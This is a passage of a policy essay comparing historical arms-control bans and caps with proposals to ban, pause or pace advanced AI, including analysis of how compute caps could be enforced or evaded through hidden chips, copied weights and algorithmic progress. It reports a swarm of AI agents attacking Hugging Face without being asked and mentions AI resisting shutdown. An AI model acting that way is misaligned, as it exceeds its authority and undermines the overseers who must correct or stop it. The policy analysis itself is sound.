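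Finding one weapons laboratory would have proved a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty gave nobody the right to look for one. Satellites were little help, because a germ-weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. A numerical limit would have been no easier to enforce, since anyone allowed to keep a flask of anthrax can grow a tonne from it.

### Ships and missiles that others could count

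The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build in the open and were easy to see. Coe and Vaynman found in the archives that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another".

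The Washington Naval Treaty's limits lasted 14 years. The treaty set no total limit on cruisers, so navies competed in building those instead. Japan also resented its share. It had asked for seven-tenths of the American tonnage and got three-fifths, and neither fraction was an obvious place to stop. Japan let the limits expire in 1936, but its army had already seized Manchuria by then, and a more obvious ratio would probably not have kept Japan in the treaty.

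The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, froze the building of new land-based missile launchers, which satellites could count. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several on each missile and added thousands. A cap on what is easy to measure can therefore miss much of the danger. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 brought in inspectors and limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. The rules were complicated, but only two governments had to agree on them. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) adds that both governments also used arms control to contain challenges to their dominance, so they had another reason to keep the limits.

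### 150 kilotons or none

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A negotiator recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that the delegations had left the number to the leaders, and that 100, 200 or 300 kilotons had all seemed possible.

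Measurement then caused more trouble than the choice of number. Each country estimated the other's tests from shock waves in the ground, and the strength of these waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb. Suppose the magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosive power, and the rock at one site makes every explosion register 0.3 higher. Anyone who ignores the rock will overestimate the bomb by a factor of

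10^(0.3/0.75) = about 2.5

so a legal test of 120 kilotons will look like an illegal one of 300.

Americans argued about this for years. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that in 1977 the Carter administration had changed its calculations so that Soviet tests of about 300 kilotons seemed legal. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that a correction for geology was necessary and that people who neglected it had wrongly accused the Soviet Union of cheating. They had the better case, and measurements made beside a Soviet bomb in 1988 supported it. The cap restrained both countries even during the dispute. It did not formally take effect until 1990, but both said they had kept to it since 1976. Before the agreement, each had tested bombs of several megatons underground, so even a 300-kiloton test would have been a large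 reduction.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero, so scientists only have to establish that a nuclear explosion happened, not how large it was. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, had separated the question of how small a test a network can detect from how accurately it can measure a test's size.

But a ban on tests is also hard to check when the tests are very small. The treaty's monitoring network can detect a one-kiloton explosion almost anywhere, but it may miss one equal to a few tonnes of ordinary explosive. In 2019 the head of a US intelligence agency said that Russia was probably carrying out very small tests, which Russia denied. The treaty is not in force because nine more states must ratify it. The encyclopaedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North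 Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even so, North Korea was the only country to openly test a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth listed 44 attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the ban on cluster bombs, and judged how each turned out. They concluded that complete bans usually work better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The table below counts their verdicts, leaving out 11 entries: three with unknown results, three unwritten understandings, four agreements against the spread of weapons, and Japan's disputed gun laws.

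| Type of limit | Attempts | Successful or generally successful |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using, having or deploying a weapon | 24 | 17 |
| Cap on numbers, or rules for partial use | 9 | 2 |

The gap is large, but Scharre and Lamberth judge some cases generously. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful despite the Soviet programme. Five of the 17 successful bans draw clear lines but are not total, because they cover only certain places, such as Antarctica and the seabed, and the same weapons remain elsewhere. One of the two successful caps, the series of limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons, has since ended.

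Governments also tend to ban weapons they do not much want. Several of the successful bans cover things like weapons on the moon and bullets whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. The caps mostly cover battleships, missiles and tanks, which no great power would have given up completely. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas but also far more useful, so states with nuclear weapons have kept them.

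Land mines allow a fairer comparison because governments have tried both a partial limit and a ban on them. In 1980 governments adopted rules on where armies could lay mines, which Scharre and Lamberth judge unsuccessful. Under the 1997 ban on mines that target people, states destroyed or gave up more than 53 million. The ban did better than the rules, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But by February 2026 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left because they feared Russia and wanted mines again.

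Submarines are a less conclusive case. Britain proposed a ban at the Washington conference, but France and others refused. Governments agreed instead that submarines must warn merchant ships and protect their crews before sinking them. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning was easy to ram or shell, and navies abandoned the rule in the Second World War. A ban might have lasted longer, but the countries that wanted submarines would not accept one.

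### Inspectors who see too much

Coe and Vaynman asked why states so seldom agree to limit weapons at all, even though arms races cost both sides money. They built a mathematical model and compared it with the dispute over Iraq's weapons, the negotiations between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

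In their explanation, inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side could exploit what it learns. Suppose a 60 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but any inspection that gives inspectors more than a 40 per cent chance also shows them how to attack. No inspection would then satisfy both sides. If better methods raised the second threshold to 80 per cent, any inspection with a 60 to 80 per cent chance of detecting cheating would work.

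Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it could not safely prove this because the office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed spies among earlier inspectors. Iraq obstructed searches, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. In the 1980s, by contrast, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify compliance with a ban on medium-range missiles. A sensor at a factory could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

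Three cases are too few to show how often this problem prevents agreements, but they show that it affects bans as well as caps. Inspections can work well once governments accept them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the strongest inspection system for each of three kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems did have major failures.

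Limiting a military technology is harder when it also has civilian uses. Between the world wars, governments could not agree to limit air forces, partly because factories could switch from building airliners to building bombers. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, would have made a limit on mechanised armies easier to check. It would also have cost the civilian economy a great deal. A wider ban can therefore be a worse choice than a narrower one even if it is easier to verify.

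### When zero is the better number

Whether a ban or a cap is easier to keep depends first on the weapon's military value. If states think they need the weapon, they will refuse a ban or abandon one when they feel threatened, so a cap may be the only limit they will accept. If they can do without it, the choice depends mainly on what other states can see and measure. Caps suit large objects that are easy to count, such as battleships and missile silos. A ban works better for gas, whose use is easy to recognise but hard to ration. Germ weapons are hard to see and can be made with equipment also used in medicine, so even a ban needs intrusive inspections.

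Someone also has to respond to violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government has often been reluctant to do so for fear of disrupting negotiations. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty banning medium-range missiles, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019. This ban also relied on numerical limits, since it covered ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and Russia said the disputed missile could fly only 480.

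## Proposals to stop, pause, pace or steer AI

Governments and companies now face a choice between banning AI and capping it. Some campaigners want to forbid anyone from building AI above a fixed level. Many people in the industry would let AI keep improving, but more slowly. A few reformers care mainly about which kinds of AI are developed first. Nearly all of them would let people keep using the AI they already have.

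### A ban on superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, want the most complete halt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argued that companies grow an AI by training it rather than designing it part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what it will want. Engineers can find and correct a weak AI's faults, but the first AI able to overpower humanity would also be the first real test of whether the corrections work, and people would not survive a failure. If that is right, going slowly only postpones the test. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 unless an international authority monitored the chips.

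Other MIRI researchers drafted a treaty in November 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitored training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the treaty's limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one of that size. Researchers keep finding ways to train more capable AI with the same compute, so the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It would last until people could develop AI safely, with no set end date.

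The bill that Sanders and Casar outlined in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had set its rules. The department would enforce the ban and oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through treaties and export controls.

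The bill's broad definition of superintelligence also covers AI that someone could easily modify to match people. The best models already match people at many tasks, so a strict regulator might order companies to withdraw systems that millions of people use. A compute limit is more predictable, because operations can be counted. But compute is only an indirect measure of the danger, as the number of missile launchers was in the 1970s.

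*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the most likely result of the present course is an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly, and that people should not take the gamble. The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

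In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help, which the government refused to give. One of the signatories, Zac Goldsmith, asked ministers what they were discussing with other countries. They answered, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that Britain regulates most AI "at the point of use", through its existing regulators. That approach works better for a biased hiring program than for an AI that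 is dangerous while its developers are still testing it.

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the group that published the letter to Burnham. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". This answers Kaczynski's complaint that people act only after the harm is plain.

### A cap on computing power

Anthony Aguirre proposed a much higher ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from AI. He would bar developers from using more than 10²⁷ operations to train an AI or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. The first figure is a thousand times MIRI's limit, and no known model had reached it when he wrote. The second is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

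Aguirre argued that AI becomes uncontrollable when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent but does only one task, and a driverless car is autonomous but only drives. He thought such tools could give people most of what they want from AI. He therefore wanted strict legal liability for developers who combine all three qualities, and lighter rules for the rest. He also proposed caps on computing power, which the United States and China would each impose at home and then agree on internationally. Security features built into the chips would help to enforce the caps.

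His caps would let AI improve for some time before anyone reached them. That makes them easier to accept than MIRI's, but a developer might build dangerous AI while staying below the cap. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather set the limit too low than take that risk.

### Pauses that end on a condition

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety rules that outside experts could audit, and governments were to impose the pause if the labs would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading lab paused, and no government forced one to. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

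Kaczynski's argument from competition explains this well, since the signatories had no way to punish a lab that carried on. But the letter was only a request, so its failure is weak evidence of what would happen if a government ordered a pause.

The institute changed its approach in October 2025. Its statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition with no fixed end date, to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. A government that thinks it is losing a race can't simply wait for such a prohibition to expire, but the second condition could keep a safe technology off the market if most people disliked it. The statement did not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met or who would enforce the prohibition.

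KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a narrower plan from 7 December. Legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The moratorium would pause one way of improving AI and leave the others open.

### Waiting periods and speed limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei changed his mind about how much caution AI needed, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could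 take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work in its offices with nearly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' support where competition law would otherwise prevent this. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

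On 30 November, Amodei (2026) followed with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit self-improvement and pace the most advanced AI in general. He also wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, even one a company used only internally. His most specific proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period.

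This would slow AI by less than the number of days suggests, because the company still has its previous model to work with. Suppose the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *w* days then sets the company back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If the new model makes research 10 per cent faster, a 75-day wait sets the company back about a week. If it doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets the company back more than five weeks. So the rule has little effect while AI is a modest help to researchers and more as AI takes over their work, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow development.

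The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate the effect over several generations of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. These are the central estimates for two milestones, and all of them are very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
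|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that the delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland can both be right because Anthropic's other research continued during those weeks, and a delay that shrinks a company's lead may hardly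 slow the technology.

California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would put similar limits into law. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the state attorney general's backing. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest labs may devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. Labs would publish monthly reports on their compute use, which independent evaluators would check. The state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest.

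A cap on the share of a lab's compute that may go to self-improvement needs frequent adjustment. If the lab's total compute doubles every six months and the state halves the share, the lab will be using as much compute on self-improvement as before within six months. To hold the amount constant, officials would have to cut the share by nearly 30 per cent every quarter. The quarterly review would therefore determine whether the law slows AI or only pauses it briefly.

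Congress could also override the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal bill that would block state laws on AI model development for three years. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to change the direction of technology more than its speed. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where *acc* stands for acceleration and *d* for defensive, among other things. People would speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking facts. This is close to Bostrom's differential development, but Buterin gave it a political purpose. He argued that people need less central power to keep them safe where defence is easier than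 attack. He pointed to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised.

His proposal has no trigger and needs no enforcer. Anyone can start on it, and a country that builds better defences does not fall behind, which is an advantage over all the other plans. But it works only if the defences are ready in time, and nobody knows how to build one against a hostile superintelligence.

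Buterin partly conceded this in January 2025. He preferred to begin with legal liability, but if something stronger was needed, he suggested equipping large AI chips to run only with weekly approval from three international bodies. The bodies would have to approve all the chips or none, so they could not single out one country or company. In an emergency, they could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would be the kind of light switch Kaczynski described, except that people would expect to turn it on again.

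| Proposal | What sets off the limit | How long it lasts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | | | |
| MIRI's treaty | Training with over 10²⁴ operations | Until AI is safe to develop | Member states |
| US and British bills | Superintelligence | Permanently | A new US department; in Britain, the government |
| Aguirre's caps | Over 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ a second in use | No set end | Governments, helped by features in the chips |
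| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Until scientists agree and the public approves | Not stated |
| **Pace** | | | |
| 2023 letter | Training anything stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Labs, or else governments |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable new model | 60 to 90 days each time, or longer | An agency |
| California's bill | Self-improvement at the largest labs | No set end, with quarterly reviews | The state's emergency office |
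| **Direction** | | | |
| Buterin's d/acc | None | No set end | Nobody |

### A car in fog

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies have to stop, and that slowing down is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the companies to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that he can hardly see his own hand. Häggström first took Amodei to be proposing 50 kilometres an hour, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

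The strength of this objection depends on how far the driver can see through the fog. A car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour and about 28 metres from 50. Slowing to 50 therefore saves a driver who can see 40 metres ahead, but only delays the fall of one who can see one metre. Amodei believes that researchers can see some way ahead by testing models and looking inside them, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Häggström, like Yudkowsky and Soares, thinks they can't see nearly far enough. A company that sees the danger must also be willing to stop, and one with rivals close behind may find reasons to keep going. This is an argument for letting a government decide, as Amodei himself proposes.

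They also disagree about how much time people need. Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add far less time than that, so Amodei's other limits would have to provide most of it. Lifland thinks people need many years. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

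### "Pause to do what?"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked people who want a pause what they would use it for. Extra time alone does not make AI safer, and companies could use a pause to stockpile chips.

Amodei asked the same thing about the 2023 letter and concluded that it made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so using them to study how AI might go wrong was like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models are good enough to learn from. He may be too hard on the letter, since its signatories did say what they wanted the labs to do. Six months would have been enough to agree on common safety rules, which the companies still didn't have three years later.

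His answer works better for a short pause than a long one. If researchers learn things from each generation of models that they could not learn from the last, a halt of decades would eventually leave them with little new to study. Supporters of a long halt therefore propose other uses for the time. Lifland would use it for diplomacy. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest finding ways to make people more intelligent, so that someone smarter than today's researchers could solve the problem. That might take a generation or more, and it would bring about the human genetic engineering that Kaczynski feared.

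A pause is also more urgent for people who expect dangerous AI soon, for example because they think self-improvement will take off next year. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, gave only about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert, and a central estimate of 2040 for the automation of all work. Anyone who agrees with Erdil and wants a pause has reason to save it for later, when there will be better models to study.

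### China, lost cures and suspicious motives

Opponents of a slowdown most often point to China. Amodei, too, argues against stopping because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This objection is strong against a halt by one country but weaker against a treaty that China has signed. It applies to the bill by Sanders and Casar because the ban would bind Americans before anyone else had agreed. How strongly it applies to Amodei's own proposals depends on how long the American lead is. A wait of a few weeks uses up little of that lead, and he would protect it by keeping advanced chips out of China.

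ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported pacing. He admitted that safety measures have "significant costs" but thought they were well worth it. According to Cappelletti, President Donald Trump resisted calls for more government oversight.

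The other main drawback of delay is losing the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If his forecast is right, a great many people would die because of a one-year delay, as Bostrom's calculation also implied. But some proposals would sacrifice much more of this good than others. Under Aguirre's caps, researchers could still use powerful specialised tools to look for cures. MIRI's limit would stop far more, and its supporters accept this because they think everybody will die otherwise.

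Some critics distrust the motives of AI companies that propose pausing or regulating AI. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and raised the possibility of a pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing days earlier. Sceptics suspected that the warning was a business strategy, and the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". When Amodei called for mandatory testing the same month, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

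The suspicion that companies profit from their own warnings is a fair reason to check what a rule would do to smaller rivals, but not to dismiss the danger, since a profitable warning can still be true. The suspicion also doesn't fit some proposals well. California's limits would apply only to the largest labs, and Häggström, who has nothing to sell, thinks Anthropic's plans are far too weak.

### What researchers and the public prefer

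In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
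| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more researchers wanted AI to go faster than wanted it to go slower. Those who wanted it faster cannot have been motivated by fear of losing to China, because the question ruled out any change in who was ahead. Presumably most of them expected AI to do more good than harm. The question did not offer stopping as an answer, and the researchers answered it before AI had begun to do much AI research itself. In July 2026, 1,386 employees asked for tools to pace AI. This suggests that opinion has moved since the researchers answered, but the employees chose to sign, so they do not show what a typical researcher thinks.

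The public is much keener on slowing down.

| Survey | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| ControlAI and YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as quickly as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% as quickly as possible |
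| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never or not until proven safe, 5% as quickly as possible |

Three of the four survey sponsors campaign for stricter limits on AI, did so at the time, or are close to people who do. A question about "smarter than human" AI may also remind respondents of films. The fourth sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, was set up to help the United States compete with China in technology, and its survey still found large support for safety rules at the expense of speed.

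The 64 per cent figure combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once somebody had proved it safe. The first group agrees with Sanders and Casar, while the second is closer to the 2025 statement. The Gallup question is about rules that happen to slow AI down, which is nearer to what Amodei wants. A politician could therefore cite these surveys in favour of a ban, a pause or slower development. None of the four questions covered how long a delay people would accept.

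## Whether a limit on AI would hold

Kaczynski thought people would have no way to put a conclusion about the right level of technology into practice. Nearly everyone who wants a limit on AI proposes to enforce it by controlling AI chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute is a better thing to regulate than data, algorithms or finished models because governments can cut off access to it, see where it is and count it.

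Governments can cut off access to AI chips because so few firms make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production if this tracking failed.

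Satellites can identify large data centres by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres.

Counting is simple multiplication. Suppose an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If 10,000 of them run for 29 days, or 2.5 million seconds, the total is

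10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.5 × 10⁶ = 10²⁵ operations

An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can roughly check the company's reported figure.

### The thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California has since adopted the same threshold. Its law counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York also uses 10²⁶, but legislators weakened its law by delaying enforcement until January 2027 and cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million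 to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Each of these laws lets developers pass the threshold, but they then take on extra duties. The laws also rely on developers to report their own figures, as Ansari points out. They show that governments can set a legal threshold as a number of operations, but not that anyone can keep AI below it.

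Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that officials had based the European threshold on 2023 technology, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms the burden.

Raising a compute limit over time makes sense if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, because the compute used to train them has grown about fivefold a year. A limit meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach would have to fall over time.

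### How far a fixed cap slips in three years

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, because they find better algorithms and data. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found a two- to sixfold gain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects measurements, most of them near threefold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, which is a little over sixfold a year.

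In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, though averaging the same data another way gives 16×.

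If efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year, a fixed cap allows *r*³ times as much effective computation after three years. The last column shows the result for MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Improvement per year | Slip in three years | Operations then needed for what takes 10²⁴ today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 4 × 10²² |
| 6.3× | 256× | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10²¹ |
| 60× | 216,000× | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

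At Ho's rate, after three years a developer still obeying MIRI's limit could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ operations today. That is Aguirre's limit, so it would take only about three years of research to make up the thousandfold difference between the two limits. To stop the permitted models from becoming more capable, officials would have to cut the limit by 90% every year.

A cap on compute might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scales. Modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, need about 6 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ operations, 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ and, by extrapolation, over 20,000 times less at 10²³. Developers who could not scale up would miss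 most of these savings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI stops improving some time after compute stops growing, but also suggests that researchers with fixed compute would learn to get more out of small training runs, as universities do.

Ho isn't fully convinced by the argument from scale. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is extrapolated by a factor of 100,000. AI had also recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, and Ho attributes much of that improvement to better data. A fixed cap would still weaken over time, though probably more slowly than the table suggests, so MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as chips.

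Developers can also get more from a small model by letting it work for longer. Ansari (2026) estimates in *Beyond Training* that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or try many times. The European and American thresholds do not account for this. Aguirre's second cap, on how fast anyone may run an AI, would cover some of it.

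### Copies and hidden chips

*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (This Barnett works at MIRI and is not the founder of Mechanize.) One way is to let someone train a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest open models, which fits on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, as Chinese companies often do, nobody can recall them. A developer who keeps a model secret and later deletes it still cannot prove that no copy survives.

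So a cap on training, unlike the speed limit in Illich's town, has to work the first time. Published models also help rivals train with less compute, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers. In an early case, developers kept 97 per cent of the large model's ability using 3 per cent of the compute. New York's law originally covered models made this way, but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed the clause.

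Hidden chips are the other danger. Public sources show which companies own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million untraced. How much those chips matter depends on the cap. The times below assume the same speed per chip as before.

| Hidden H100s | How easily others could find them | Time to reach MIRI's 10²⁴ | Time to reach Aguirre's 10²⁷ |
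|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hardly at all; they fit in a shipping container | 9.5 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | With difficulty; the cooling looks like a hospital's | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly, unless the owner hides them deliberately | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Probably, since they are difficult to hide | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Aguirre's cap is much easier to enforce at present, because breaking it would take either a huge site or a very long time. MIRI's cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but someone could break it with a shipping container of chips running for most of a year, which is why MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Without limits on research, Aguirre's cap would not stay easier to enforce. After three years of tenfold annual progress, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could train in a month a model that takes 10²⁷ operations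 to train today.

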